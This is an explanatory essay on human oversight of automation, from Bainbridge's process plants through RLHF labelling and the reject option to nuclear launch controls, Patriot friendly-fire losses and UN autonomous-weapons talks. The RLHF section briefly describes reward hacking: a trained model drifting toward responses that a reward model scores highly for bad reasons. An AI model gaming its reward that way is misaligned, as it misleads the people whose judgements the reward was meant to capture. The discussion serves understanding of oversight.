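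Two versions of the undersea vehicle could both need the operator's approval before they cut anything. One shows the operator live video of the line, and the other shows only the words "fishing rope: cut?" Both are at level 5 on the 1978 scale. In the 2000 model, they match at the decision stage but differ at the analysis stage, where the second computer does all the analysis and displays only its conclusion. In Sterz and colleagues' terms, the second operator has causal power because they can refuse the cut, but lacks epistemic access because they can't discover that the "rope" is a cable.

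Parasuraman and colleagues wanted designers to choose a level of automation for each stage mainly by its effects on the person, and then by the automation's reliability and the consequences of a wrong action. They reasoned that automation "does not merely supplant but changes human activity".

### Bainbridge's argument

The best-known account of that change, Lisanne Bainbridge's *Ironies of Automation* (1983), was by then seventeen years old. It dealt mainly with process plants, with some examples from aircraft. Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, started from the designer's view that operators are unreliable and that a good system should do without them. But designers can automate only the tasks that somebody knows how to automate. The operator is left with an arbitrary collection of other tasks, like those Licklider had described in 1960, and the designer may have provided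 little support for them. Bainbridge noted that designers make errors too, although people with figures on this were reluctant to publish them.

The most important task left to the operator is taking over when something goes wrong, and automation removes the practice this requires. Experienced operators can move a plant smoothly from one output to another with few adjustments, while beginners make the output swing back and forth around the target. The difference lies largely in the size and timing of their adjustments. Bainbridge pointed out that these skills fade without use, so an expert who has spent a long time monitoring may control the plant like a beginner. If the plant then behaves oddly, the operator can't easily tell whether the cause is a fault or their own clumsy correction. Operators also usually have to take over when the plant is already in trouble, which requires more skill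 than normal operation.

Knowledge fades in a similar way. People recall what they use often, and learn how a plant behaves by acting on it and seeing the result. Bainbridge worried that the automated plants of 1983 depended on the skills of supervisors who had once run them by hand, and that the next generation would lack that experience. Operators also need to know what the plant is currently doing. In manually controlled plants, some came to the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to see how the plant was behaving. A supervisor who must take over suddenly has to act without that preparation.

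The operator's other remaining task is monitoring, which people do badly. Citing laboratory research on vigilance, Bainbridge wrote that even a highly motivated person cannot keep their attention for more than about half an hour on a display where very little happens. An automatic alarm must do the watching instead, but then somebody has to notice if the alarm fails. Making operators keep a log doesn't solve this, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

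Even an alert operator would have trouble checking the computer. The owners installed it because it could weigh more factors than a person, faster and more precisely. Nobody can repeat its calculations in real time, so the operator can judge only whether its decisions look acceptable. Bainbridge called this "an impossible task", since the operator has no good basis for judging those decisions if the owners chose a computer because human judgement was inadequate for them.

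That last step is too strong as a general rule, because some results are easier to check than to produce. For example, a driver can see that a route ends in the wrong town without being able to calculate the shortest one. The step is more convincing when the process is fast or when a bad decision looks normal until its effects appear. The argument about lost practice depends only on the weaker assumptions that unused skills decay and that emergencies require them.

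Bainbridge summed up the problem as a paradox in which automation gives the operator a task that only someone already controlling the process could do. Some operators seem to have found their own solution. At one automated plant Bainbridge knew of, managers had to be present at night because the operators would otherwise switch the process to manual. She told the story to show how much people value their skills, but manual control also gave the night shift the practice it would need in an emergency.

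### Bainbridge's remedies

The right response to a failure depends on how much time it leaves. Bainbridge thought the system should shut itself down if stopping the process is simple and cheap, but an aircraft in the air has to be stabilised. For failures that unfold within a few seconds and without warning, she wanted a reliable automatic response, whatever it cost. If nobody could provide one, and the consequences of failure were unacceptable, the plant should not be built. When a failure is slightly slower, a person can "buy time" with responses practised until they are automatic. An operator who has several minutes can work out what is happening and shut the process down by hand.

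To preserve skill, Bainbridge suggested letting operators control the process by hand for a short period in each shift. If managers dismissed this idea, she argued, they had to provide simulators. Operators can learn how a plant generally behaves on a crude simulator, but they need a realistic one to learn fast and accurate reactions. Since nobody can simulate an unknown fault, she thought training should also cover general problem-solving strategies. She found it ironic to train operators to follow written procedures and then rely on their intelligence in situations the procedures didn't cover.

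Several of her proposals concern the machine:

- Alarms should cover any rare event that someone must notice quickly, and some alarms may need alarms of their own. Too many flashing lights, however, will confuse the operator.
- A computer whose decisions a person must monitor in detail should use methods, and work at a speed, that the person can follow, even if this is less efficient.
- Automatic systems should fail obviously.

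Good automation tends to hide failures in the equipment it controls. If a tank develops a slowly growing leak, a controller that holds the level steady will open the inlet valve a little further each hour. The level stays normal until the valve is fully open, then drops. Bainbridge therefore wanted the automatic system to report unusual movements, such as the valve's steady opening.

She rejected the popular idea of keeping operators alert by making the computer fail more often, because they would stop trusting it. The planted errors that Mitchell and colleagues recommend raise the same problem. If reviewers can't tell which errors were planted, and nobody tells them afterwards, they may come to think the software is worse than it is.

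Most of these measures cancel some of the savings in money or efficiency that automation was supposed to bring. Bainbridge suspected that the most successful systems, which rarely need a person, might require the most spending on training.

### Human-centred automation

In 1991 Charles Billings of NASA set out a philosophy of human-centred automation for aircraft. He argued that because the pilot bears the ultimate responsibility for a flight's safety, the pilot must be in command. Pilots therefore had to be involved, informed and able to monitor the automatic systems. The systems had to be predictable and to monitor the pilots in turn. Pilots also had to know what the systems were going to do, and the systems needed information about what the pilots intended.

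This early endorsement of human control as a principle for highly automated machines was more specific than most, and some of it translates directly into design requirements. *Automation* (2003), a later design standard from the US Federal Aviation Administration, requires an automated system to keep its user informed of its operating mode, intent, function and output, and of any failure or degradation.

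Other parts are harder to build. A display can show pilots which mode the autopilot is in, but it can't keep them attentive through a long cruise or preserve their skill at flying by hand. Billings's premise also doesn't guarantee the conclusion, since an airline could hold pilots responsible without giving them the means of control.

### Does more automation make recovery worse?

If Bainbridge was right, each increase in automation should improve ordinary performance but make people worse at coping when the automation fails. Christopher Wickens, a psychologist who helped develop the 2000 model, examines this prediction in *Human-Automation Interaction Research* (Hancock, Jagacinski and colleagues, 2013). Wickens defines a greater "degree of automation" as either giving the computer more authority or automating a later stage, such as choosing an action as well as analysing information.

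On the conventional view, a higher degree of automation improves routine performance and reduces workload, but people know less about what is going on (they lose "situation awareness") and respond worse to failures. Wickens describes two causes, complacency (relying too much on the automation) and the generation effect (people remember actions they chose themselves better than actions chosen for them). Wickens cites Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009, as an example of the harm when automation fails.

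Wickens calls this model elegant but perhaps too simple. In 2010 he and four co-authors reported that increasing automation enough to improve routine performance did not necessarily worsen the response to failure. This is evidence that the trade-off is not inevitable, though it may still be common. In 2014 Linda Onnasch, Wickens and two co-authors pooled 18 experiments and found that recovery from failure was generally worse with more automation. The harm was most likely once the automation moved from analysing information to selecting the action.

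Designers can therefore look for what helps operators recover when automation fails. Wickens suggests displays that make the system's state easy to grasp, and training that teaches people how the automation works and to "expect the unexpected". In a 2006 experiment by Kaber and colleagues, people supervised a remote rover whose automation changed during the task. Sounds and visual signals about the automation improved their performance and reduced the loss of situation awareness.

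Another approach, adaptive automation, varies the automation according to what the operator needs. Bainbridge describes a 1979 arrangement in which the computer took over some decisions when one other task was waiting for an operator steering by hand, or three for an operator using an autopilot. In the same 2013 article as Wickens, Raja Parasuraman reports that adaptive automation at least partly reduced complacency, unbalanced workload and the loss of situation awareness in experiments. Glenn Wilson, another contributor, warns that help at the wrong moment can interfere with the operator and add to the work. The right moment is especially hard to find when the operator mostly monitors, because there is so little behaviour to go by.

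It is also uncertain how well these results apply outside the laboratory. Jamieson and Skraaning, replying to Kaber's criticisms of the levels of automation, agreed that researchers should move away from "constrained artificial situations" and study the problems that designers of real operating environments face. They accepted that models based on how people process information may not describe what operators do in complex systems, and complained of a "frustrating discrepancy" between the models' predictions and real life. A plant's designer cannot safely infer from the level of automation how well its operators will recover from a failure, and has to test them with realistic failures.

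## People who label data and correct models in machine learning

People who label data for machine learning help to build a model, a program that learns a task from examples. Unlike a plant operator, who supervises a process while it runs, they may finish their work before anyone uses the model. Kimura and Tanaka (2020), in *New Perspective of Interpretability of Deep Neural Networks*, describe human-in-the-loop machine learning as a circle in which people train, tune and test an algorithm. This loop runs from the model to the person and back to the next version of the model.

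### Active learning

Many models learn from labelled examples, such as headlines that a person has marked as about savings bonds or not. Text is easy to collect, but labelling it takes people's time, and labelling at random wastes much of that time when the category is rare. Lewis and Gale (1994), in *A Sequential Algorithm for Training Text Classifiers*, describe a category that covers one text in 1,000. Someone who labels 500 texts at random has about a 61 per cent chance of finding none in that category.

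Active learning uses the model to choose what the person labels. Lewis and Gale, who worked at AT&T Bell Laboratories, called their version uncertainty sampling. It repeats a short cycle:

1. Train a first classifier on a few labelled examples.
2. Use it to estimate the probability that each unlabelled item belongs to the category.
3. Pick the items with probabilities closest to 0.5, where the classifier is least certain.
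4. Ask a person to label them.
5. Retrain on all the labels so far and go back to step 2.

Suppose a classifier for savings bonds has scored five headlines, and the person has time to label two:

| Headline | Estimated probability | Distance from 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Treasury cuts savings bond rate | 0.96 | 0.46 |
| Flood victims may cash bonds early | 0.58 | 0.08 |
| Bail bond firm faces inquiry | 0.47 | 0.03 |
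| Senate debates highway budget | 0.12 | 0.38 |
| Home team wins cup final | 0.01 | 0.49 |

The person labels the second and third headlines, answering yes for the one about flood victims and no for the one about the bail firm. After retraining, the classifier can treat "bail" as evidence against the category, which changes its scores for every other headline containing the word. Labels for the first and last headlines would have improved it little, since it probably classified those correctly already.

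Lewis and Gale tested the method on 319,463 Associated Press headlines in ten rare categories. They started with three examples of a category and added four labels at a time until they had 999. In six categories, the resulting classifiers did better on average than classifiers trained on all 319,463 headlines. Lewis and Gale suspected that this was because their way of selecting words worked badly with large training sets. The fairer comparison is with labelling randomly chosen headlines, which in some cases took 500 times as many labels to do equally well.

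Lewis and Gale call the person in the cycle a "teacher", but no person filled that role in their experiment. The computer looked up each answer from keywords that the news agency had already attached to its stories. The keywords were so imprecise that the "bonds" category included an obituary of the ornithologist James Bond. Using a computer also removed the problem of boredom. Andersen and Maalej (2023) warn in *Design Patterns for Machine Learning Based Systems with Human-in-the-Loop* that active learning tends to become tedious at scale.

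### Interactive machine learning

In interactive machine learning, a person looks at what the model has learned and decides what to correct, whereas in active learning the program chooses the questions. *A Design Tool for Camera-based Interaction* (Fails and Olsen, 2003) describes Crayons, a program for designers who knew nothing about image processing. A designer who wants a camera to follow a hand paints a few pixels of a photograph as "skin" and a few as "background". Crayons trains a classifier on these pixels and colours the rest of the picture to show how the classifier labels it. In one example, the first classifier labelled much of the hand as background, so the designer painted more skin. The second found most of the hand but also labelled some of the background as skin, and another correction largely fixed that.

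Fails and Olsen wanted retraining to take one to three seconds, which ruled out the neural networks of the time, so they used decision trees. Fast retraining also meant that each classifier could be less accurate, because the designer could correct a bad guess at once. Fails and Olsen hoped to cut the time needed to build a classifier from weeks to minutes.

Their companion paper, *Interactive Machine Learning* (2003), contrasted the approach with classical machine learning, in which training can take days. In his course slides, Brad Knox later defined interactive machine learning as a tight loop in which a person observes the results of learning and intentionally acts as a teacher. By that definition, customers are not doing interactive machine learning when a company quietly collects their clicks as training data.

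The designer using Crayons can see the whole image, including any patch the classifier has confidently misclassified. Uncertainty sampling would be unlikely to select that patch for labeling.

### Paid crowds

Deep learning, which uses large neural networks, needed far more labels than one designer could produce. Yang, Drake and colleagues (2018) report in *Leveraging Crowdsourcing Data For Deep Active Learning* that between 2007 and 2010 about 49,000 workers labelled the 3.2 million images of ImageNet, a dataset behind much of the progress in computer vision. The workers, who averaged about 65 images each, came from Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. Yang and colleagues say that the people who commission such work usually assume the labellers are "anonymous and disposable".

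Labellers make mistakes, so a common precaution is to have several people label each item and take the majority answer. If each worker is right 80 per cent of the time and their errors are independent, the majority of three is right about 90 per cent of the time. The benefit shrinks if a confusing picture misleads everyone in the same way. Other methods estimate each worker's reliability and give the better workers more weight. *Active Query Selection for Crowd-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Erskine, Yamagata and Santos-Rodríguez, 2025) traces this idea to a 1979 model by Dawid and Skene.

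Sometimes only the user knows the right label. Yang and colleagues worked on recognising what people want when they speak to Alexa, Amazon's voice assistant. Alexa can ask "do you want to shop?", and the answer confirms the request and supplies a label. But users may ignore the question or answer at random, and each question bothers the customer. Yang and colleagues therefore tried to train the model with as few questions as possible.

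### Learning from comparisons

For some tasks, nobody can write down the correct answer, but people can say which of two attempts is better. Christiano and colleagues (2017), in *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences*, asked people to compare pairs of short clips of a program's behaviour. A second program, the reward model, learned to predict their preferences and then scored the first program's behaviour in their place. The aim was again to ask as few questions as possible, so they chose the clips on which several versions of the reward model disagreed most, which is a form of active learning. According to *Leveraging Human Guidance for Deep Reinforcement Learning Tasks* (2019), people had to give feedback on as little as 1 per cent of the program's actions.

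This is reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. The reward model gives each response a score, r, and developers commonly turn the scores into a predicted preference with the Bradley–Terry formula:

```
probability that people prefer A to B = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))
```

If A scores 2 and B scores 1, the formula predicts that people will choose A about 73 per cent of the time. If they choose B, training moves the two scores closer together or reverses their order. Once the reward model predicts people's choices well enough, reinforcement learning adjusts the main model to produce high-scoring responses more often.

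OpenAI applied the method to the language model GPT-3 in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022). It first fine-tuned the model on answers written by people, then trained the reward model on people's rankings of its outputs. The resulting model, InstructGPT, followed instructions better than GPT-3. *Structured Like a Language Model* (2022) reports that OpenAI recruited about 40 labellers through Upwork and Scale AI.

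RLHF is still widely used. *Meta-Learned Reward Shaping for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) calls it a "cornerstone" of the training that follows a language model's initial training on text. But the human part can be small. *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2026) distinguishes an online version, in which developers collect more comparisons during training, from an offline one that uses only comparisons collected beforehand. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) covers newer methods in which another AI model supplies the feedback. *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) says that the reason for relying on a reward model is to save costs.

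A reward model also gives some responses high scores for bad reasons. Reinforcement learning tends to lead the model being trained toward these responses, because it reinforces whatever scores well. The people who made the comparisons may never see them.

### The reject option

In all these methods, the person's work improves a later version of the model. The reject option instead involves a person in the current decision. The model gives an answer only when its confidence is high enough, and otherwise passes the case to a person.

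C. K. Chow of IBM derived the best rule for doing this in early work on character recognition, then showed how it trades errors against rejections in a 1970 paper, which Agrawala (1977) reprinted in *Machine Recognition of Patterns*. Machines that read printed characters could reject a doubtful one and leave it for "rescan or manual inspection". Under Chow's rule, the machine rejects a case when its chance of being wrong exceeds a threshold, t:

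```
t = (cost of rejecting − cost of a correct answer) / (cost of an error − cost of a correct answer)
```

Suppose an error costs 100, a review costs 4 and a correct answer costs nothing. If the machine has a probability p of being wrong, accepting its answer costs 100p on average. A perfect reviewer costs 4 and leaves no errors, so asking one is worthwhile when p is above a threshold of 4/100, or 4 per cent.

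A reviewer who catches only half the errors still costs 4 but leaves an average error cost of 50p. Asking this reviewer is worthwhile when 100p is greater than 4 + 50p, or when p exceeds 8 per cent. For a reviewer who catches one error in ten, the threshold is 40 per cent. If the half-effective reviewer also spoils 2 per cent of the machine's correct answers, at a cost of 100 each, the threshold rises from 8 to about 11.5 per cent.

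The arithmetic explains the attraction of reviewing only some cases. Take 1,000 cases, of which 900 have a 1 per cent chance of error and 100 have a 20 per cent chance:

| Review | Cost of reviews | Expected errors left | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 29 | 2,900 |
| Half-effective reviewer, 100 uncertain cases | 400 | 19 | 2,300 |
| Perfect reviewer, 100 uncertain cases | 400 | 9 | 1,300 |
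| Perfect reviewer, all cases | 4,000 | 0 | 4,000 |

At these prices, reviewing everything costs more than reviewing nothing. The result depends on whose costs are counted. If an error costs a patient 100 and the insurer 10, an insurer that counts only its own losses will set the threshold for a perfect reviewer at 40 per cent and send none of these cases to a person.

Chow's rule is based on how uncertain the machine is, not on which cases a particular person handles well. A more recent approach, "learning to defer", includes the human expert's decisions in the loss that training tries to reduce, as *Mastering Multiple-Expert Routing* (2025) explains. But handing over the whole case can waste information. In an example from *To Ask or Not to Ask* (2025), a machine has a patient's vital signs and an expert knows the patient's medical history. If either decides alone, the other's information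 goes unused, so it can be better to give the expert's information to the model. Learning to defer also depends on the expert's behaviour staying the same. *Beyond Augmented-Action Surrogates for Multi-Expert Learning-to-Defer* (2026) does not analyse changes in expert behaviour, and it warns against relying too much on imperfect experts.

### When the model is confident and wrong

The reject option works only if cases with a reported 1 per cent chance of error are wrong about 1 per cent of the time. Suppose that 50 of the 900 confident cases arrive on a new form, and the model misreads 30 of them but still reports a 1 per cent chance of error for each. Those 30 errors cost 3,000, and even a perfect reviewer prevents none of them because the cases are never sent for review.

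The wrong refusal of the knee operation could be missed in the same way. A lapsed policy is a clear reason to refuse, so the software might rate its decision as almost certainly correct. The clerk who would have noticed the patient's current policy would then never open the file.

Researchers have long known about the problem. Chow showed that, if the probabilities are right, an engineer can calculate a machine's error rate from its rejections without checking any answers. In 1972, Fukunaga and Kessell tried this with models whose settings were estimated from limited data, and the calculation drastically underestimated the real error rate. *Multiple Reject Thresholds* shows that Chow's rule does not give the best balance between errors and rejections when the probabilities are wrong, and proposes a separate threshold for each class.

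Adjusting thresholds doesn't help much with a case unlike anything in the training data. *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues, 2021) separates ambiguity from novelty. A smudged character that could be a 3 or an 8 is ambiguous, and a good model will give both digits a middling probability. A letter from an unfamiliar alphabet is novel, and a model trained only to tell 3s from 8s may label it an 8 with high confidence. Many common classifiers can't detect novelty because they learn the boundary between classes but not which inputs are normal. Developers can add a filter that compares each case with the training data and rejects the unusual ones.

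Such a filter might catch the new form, but probably not the knee claim, which looks like thousands of others. To find errors like that, someone must also check cases where the model is confident. If a reviewer checks a random 45 of the 900, at a cost of 180, the sample has about a 79 per cent chance of including at least one of the 30 misread forms. Andersen and Maalej describe a more active method, "Trick the Model", in which people look for inputs that make a model confidently wrong and developers then add training examples to fix the weakness.

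### Why labelling spread

Developers adopted labelling although no law or ethics code required it. They probably did so because they could measure how much the labels improved a model, and could sell the better model. Lewis and Gale, for example, scored their classifiers from 0 to 1 on a measure that combines the share of relevant headlines a classifier finds with the share of its choices that are relevant. For stories about Burma, the score rose from 0.03 with ten labels to 0.65 with 999.

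An insurer has less to gain from paying a clerk to review refusals than a company has from paying for labels. When the clerk catches an error, the patient gets most of the benefit and the insurer has to pay a claim. The insurer may never find out about the errors the clerk misses. A model can also draw on the same label in every later decision, while a review covers only one case, and labelling doesn't keep a customer waiting.

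OpenAI's paper *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* thanks two colleagues in its acknowledgements for pointing out that an automatic measure of truthfulness had overstated the models' improvement. Such an error matters to a developer because customers may notice that the product is worse than its score.

### Trained by people, reviewed by nobody

Andersen and Maalej collected ten design patterns for "human-in-the-loop" systems, and divided most of them between training and operation. Some of them show how little the label reveals about a particular decision:

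| Pattern | What the person does | Can the person change the current decision? |
|---|---|---|
| Active learning | Labels items that the model selects | No |
| Trick the Model | Looks for inputs that the model gets wrong | No |
| Continuous learning | Labels new data while the system is in use | No, only later ones |
| Active moderation | Decides the cases the model is unsure of | Yes, in those cases |
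| Recommendation system | Makes every decision, with the model's advice | Yes |

People can easily mistake continuous learning for review because labelers see real cases while the product runs, but their labels take effect only when developers retrain the model. Active moderation is another name for the reject option, and whether a person is in the loop varies from case to case. In the example of 1,000 cases, a person is in the loop for 100, and the other 900 go out without anyone looking at them. A vendor could describe the whole product as having a human in the loop.

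The 40 or so labellers who worked on InstructGPT affected how it answered everyone who used it, which is more influence than any clerk can have by approving one letter at a time. So it matters who labellers are and what instructions they get. But their influence is on the model's general tendencies. If the insurer buys a language model that people trained with thousands of comparisons, and lets it send refusals by itself, nobody reviews the letter about the knee operation.

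## People who authorise the use of weapons

Unlike a labeller, someone who authorises a weapon decides on a particular use of force, often within minutes, and can't undo it. In debates about weapons, "human in the loop" came to mean that a machine may be ready to fire but must wait for a person's permission. The US military had built this kind of requirement into its nuclear weapons long before the debates about robotic weapons.

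### Two keys and a code

The American two-person rule bars anyone from being alone with a nuclear weapon or its launch equipment. Each of the two must know the task well enough to notice if the other does something wrong. In the underground centres that control Minuteman missiles, the key switches are too far apart for one officer to turn both, so two officers must turn them together. A launch normally also needs a matching command from a second centre. A command from a single centre only starts a timer, which gives the other centres time to cancel the launch.

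Locks protect against people who get hold of a weapon without permission. By 1960 the United States kept nuclear weapons at allied bases in Europe, and members of Congress who visited found little more than an American sentry to prevent unauthorised use. In June 1962 President Kennedy signed National Security Action Memorandum 160, which ordered "permissive action links" for these weapons. These are coded switches that block the arming circuit until someone enters the right code. The people who handle the weapon don't have the code until their superiors release it.

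These measures make human consent a physical condition of launch. If the officers do nothing, the missile stays where it is, so the officers are gates in Baum and Laux's sense. They only have to judge whether an order is genuine, which they can do by checking it against sealed codes in the launch centre. Engineers can test whether a lock holds, and inspectors can drill the crews, so the evidence that the control works doesn't depend on a signature. Designers could accept that inaction blocks a launch because other centres can launch the same missiles if one crew fails to act.

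The control is narrow, however, because a US president can order a launch without anyone else's agreement, and the officers don't get to decide whether the order is wise. In 1973 Major Harold Hering, who was training as a launch officer, asked how he could know that an order came from a sane president. The Air Force took him off the course and later discharged him.

Even a lock can be a check in name only. Bruce Blair, a former Minuteman launch officer, wrote in 2004 that the Air Force had kept the missiles' unlock codes set to eight zeros until 1977 so that they wouldn't delay a launch. The Air Force has denied ever using that code. But nobody disputes that checks have failed when they depended only on people following a procedure. In August 2007, a bomber crew unknowingly flew six nuclear warheads from North Dakota to Louisiana after airmen skipped inspections that would have revealed them.

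### From "in the loop" to "meaningful human control"

In a drone strike, the loop is the cycle of finding a target, deciding to attack it, attacking and checking the result. In a May 2009 plan for its unmanned aircraft, the US Air Force forecast that people would increasingly be "on the loop", "monitoring the execution of certain decisions" (quoted in the newsletter essay *Human In The Loop Required. Or was that On the Loop?*).

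The essay attributes the change mainly to staffing. If one pilot could look after several aircraft, the Air Force could keep fifty patrols in the air with 150 pilots instead of 570. But a pilot with four aircraft can give each only a quarter of their attention. The plan was more cautious about lethal decisions, and left political and military leaders to settle the legal and ethical questions first.

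Three years later, in *Losing Humanity*, Human Rights Watch divided weapons into three classes, with the human in, on or out of the loop, so that it could say what a treaty should ban. It counted barely supervised weapons as out of the loop to try to stop states from escaping a ban by seating someone in front of a screen.

Even a person who has to approve every shot may know almost nothing about the target. In 2013 Article 36, a British campaign group, called for "meaningful human control" over individual attacks. In a 2016 paper for the group, Heather Roff and Richard Moyes argued that a person exercises no substantive control by pressing a fire button because a computer indicates a target. They wanted predictable and reliable technology, accurate information for the user, a chance to intervene in time, and accountability. These conditions overlap with those that Sterz and colleagues later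 set for effective oversight.

How much control a person has when authorising an attack depends on what counts as one attack. An officer might approve a single missile against a tank they can see, or a weapon that circles over a valley for six hours and strikes any tank it finds. A person approves both before they fire, but the second approval covers targets that nobody has seen, and a school bus may have stopped beside one of them by the time the weapon strikes.

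### What the US directive requires

US policy leaves room for the second kind of permission. The Department of Defense published *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2012), better known as Directive 3000.09, two days after *Losing Humanity* came out, and replaced the directive in January 2023 with a new version under the same title. According to the department's 2023 announcement, the central requirement is that a weapon's design must let the people in charge of it apply "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force".

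The directive does not require a person in the loop for each engagement. It defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once switched on, can "select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator", as quoted in *Defining Autonomy* from CSIS, a Washington research centre. Requiring someone to approve every target would prohibit that whole category. The directive sets requirements but, as Breaking Defense (2023) reported, does not prohibit any particular weapon. In a 2018 paper for UN talks, the US government said that the appropriate level of judgement varies with the weapon and the situation, and that a commander can exercise judgement without manual control by deciding how, when and where to use the weapon.

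The strictest requirement in this policy is that senior Pentagon officials approve most autonomous weapons before development and again before fielding. Some operator-supervised systems that defend a ship or base against fast attacks are exempt. The reviews could stop a bad design, but they take place long before anyone knows the conditions a particular weapon will be used in. Human Rights Watch (2023) urged the department to make its reviews transparent and limit its use of waivers. It also pointed out that the directive doesn't cover the CIA, which has been active in armed drone operations.

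On 5 June 2026 President Trump signed the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which gave the department, by then renamed the Department of War, 90 days to update the directive. The department must then review it every year. It is unclear whether the department met the 3 September deadline. The memorandum requires AI systems to be controllable, meaning that someone can monitor a system and correct it as needed, which describes a person on the loop. The memorandum mentions human oversight once, in a complaint that America's competitors have little regard for it.

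U.S. Senator Mark Kelly introduced the *Ultimate Human Responsibility in Defense Systems Act of 2026*, a bill to require human judgement when autonomous weapons use force. According to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, draft Senate rules on such weapons face an uncertain path through the full Congress. A House committee's version leaves more to the Pentagon.

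### The Patriot losses of 2003

The Patriot, an American air-defence system, has already shown that a person's permission to fire can add little. Its radar tracks objects, and its computer classifies them as aircraft or types of missile. Depending on the setting, either the crew fires or the system fires unless the crew stops it.

On 23 March 2003, early in the invasion of Iraq, a Patriot crew near the Kuwaiti border was watching for Iraqi ballistic missiles. A symbol on the screen indicated that an anti-radiation missile, a type that homes in on radar, was coming straight towards them. The system sent the object an electronic query that friendly aircraft answer automatically, and got no reply. The crew had about one minute to decide. They fired and destroyed a British Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait, killing both airmen on board, Flight Lieutenants Kevin Main and David Williams.

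The British Ministry of Defence published its board of inquiry's findings in 2004. The Patriot crew had followed their rules for self-defence, but the board found several causes behind their mistake:

- The computer's criteria for an anti-radiation missile were very broad. The manufacturer's software covered missiles from around the world, not just those Iraq was likely to have.
- The Tornado's identification equipment had probably lost power without the airmen knowing.
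- The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew had little access to the wider picture of air traffic.
- Training had taught crews to react quickly and trust the system, and had not focused on recognising false alarms.

The board thought that if the crew had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. The crew had the power to hold fire but no good reason to use it, because they had no way of knowing this and waiting could have killed them if the target had been a real missile.

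Ten days later, Patriot missiles killed Lieutenant Nathan White, a US Navy pilot, after the system mistook his F/A-18 for a ballistic missile. In *Army of None* (2018), Paul Scharre, a former Pentagon official who helped write the 2012 directive, recounts that a commander ordered the launchers made ready in case the missile was real. The commander had meant to prepare for a decision about whether to fire, but the system was in automatic mode and fired once the launchers were ready.

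In 2005, a task force of the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, reported on Patriot's performance. Patriot batteries had engaged nine ballistic missiles, while coalition aircraft had flown about 41,000 sorties. If the computer mistook a friendly aircraft for a missile on only one sortie in 10,000, it would produce about four false warnings alongside the nine real ones, so almost a third of the warnings would be wrong. Operators who learned to trust the system in exercises full of enemy missiles would expect a much smaller share.

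The task force criticised the electronic identification of friendly aircraft and the poor sharing of information between units. It also found that Patriot's largely automatic operation suited a heavy missile attack but not the conditions over Iraq. It recommended more operator involvement, which it recognised would require changes to software, displays and training.

### Is approval at machine speed control?

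Ingvild Bode and Tom Watts, in *Meaning-less Human Control* (2021), found the same pattern across air-defence systems. As militaries automated more functions over several decades, operators went from actively controlling the systems to supervising them. Their remaining role was minimal, but it became impossibly complex at critical moments. To question a target, operators need to understand how the system chose it, know what else is in the sky and have time to think. Bode and Watts found that operators often lacked all three. They also argued that by using such systems, militaries were setting a low standard for acceptable human control before diplomats had agreed on one.

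Their argument relies heavily on accidents, so it can't show how often operators stop a wrong engagement. Such successes rarely lead to a public inquiry.

The roboticist Noel Sharkey, a campaigner against autonomous weapons, took a stricter position in a 2016 essay, wanting a person to deliberate about each target before an attack. *Staying in the Loop* ranks weapons on a scale much like Sheridan and Verplank's. Sharkey rejected weapons that propose a target for a person to approve, because of automation bias, and those that give a person only a short time to veto an attack.

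States that prefer flexible judgement can point to cases where deliberation would be fatal. A missile that appears 15 kilometres from a ship and flies at 300 metres a second arrives in 50 seconds. If an officer needs 20 seconds to judge each target, they can approve shots at two missiles in that time, so an attack with six would leave four unopposed. The ship is safer if the officer switches on an automatic defence in advance and watches for mistakes.

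The two sides could agree that an approval given in a few seconds adds little and still draw opposite conclusions. A supporter of flexibility would drop the approval and rely on testing, limits on where the weapon operates, and the commander's earlier decision. A critic would ban the weapon or restrict it to situations where it could hit few people by mistake. An automatic defence is easier to justify for a ship alone at sea than for a battery under a busy air route, even if the software is identical.

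The war in Ukraine has added a practical reason to reduce the operator's role. Most drones there need a constant link to an operator, and jamming the link makes them useless. CSIS reports that a strike by a single small drone typically takes three to six people, including a commander who decides whether to attack. It argues that the United States should start experimenting with autonomy now, partly because Russia is already fielding fully autonomous systems. This seems to conflict with its statement elsewhere that nobody has yet fielded true end-to-end autonomy on a drone.

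CSIS also wants the directive to cover software that selects targets and directs other weapons. This would be useful to both sides of the argument, because if software chooses the target and a drone pilot only carries out the attack, a review of the drone alone would miss the most important decision.

### The UN talks

Governments have discussed autonomous weapons for more than ten years under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that covers arms such as landmines and blinding lasers. An expert group's draft, the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), provisionally describes a lethal autonomous weapon as one that can identify, select and engage a target without intervention. Governments have had more trouble agreeing on what a person must do. The Cove, an Australian Army website, compares some of the wording in use:

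| Who uses it | Wording |
|---|---|
| United States | "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force" |
| United Kingdom | "appropriate human oversight" |
| NATO | "appropriate levels of judgment and care" |
| 42 states, in a joint statement of September 2025 | "meaningful human control" |

None of these phrases, read literally, requires someone to approve each strike, so a government could endorse any of them and still disagree with its allies about the weapon over the valley.

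At the convention's review conference in Geneva in November 2026, Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed negotiating binding rules. JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) reports that most participating governments thought the existing laws of war were not designed for automated targeting. Campaigners counted 98 states that supported a binding instrument or were open to negotiating one. The International Committee of the Red Cross also wanted binding rules to preserve meaningful human control.

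The United States preferred voluntary norms. Russia maintained that humanitarian law already governs these weapons, and had earlier argued that the talks must balance humanitarian concerns against states' defence interests. The convention works by consensus, so either country alone could block a mandate.

*Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (2026) describes the last night of the talks. Its author, Magnus Løvold, works for a group that campaigns for a treaty. At about two in the morning, the draft still proposed to "negotiate" an instrument that included prohibitions and restrictions. Russia reportedly objected to those words. By half past three, the draft said "elaborate" instead of "negotiate" and no longer mentioned prohibitions and restrictions.

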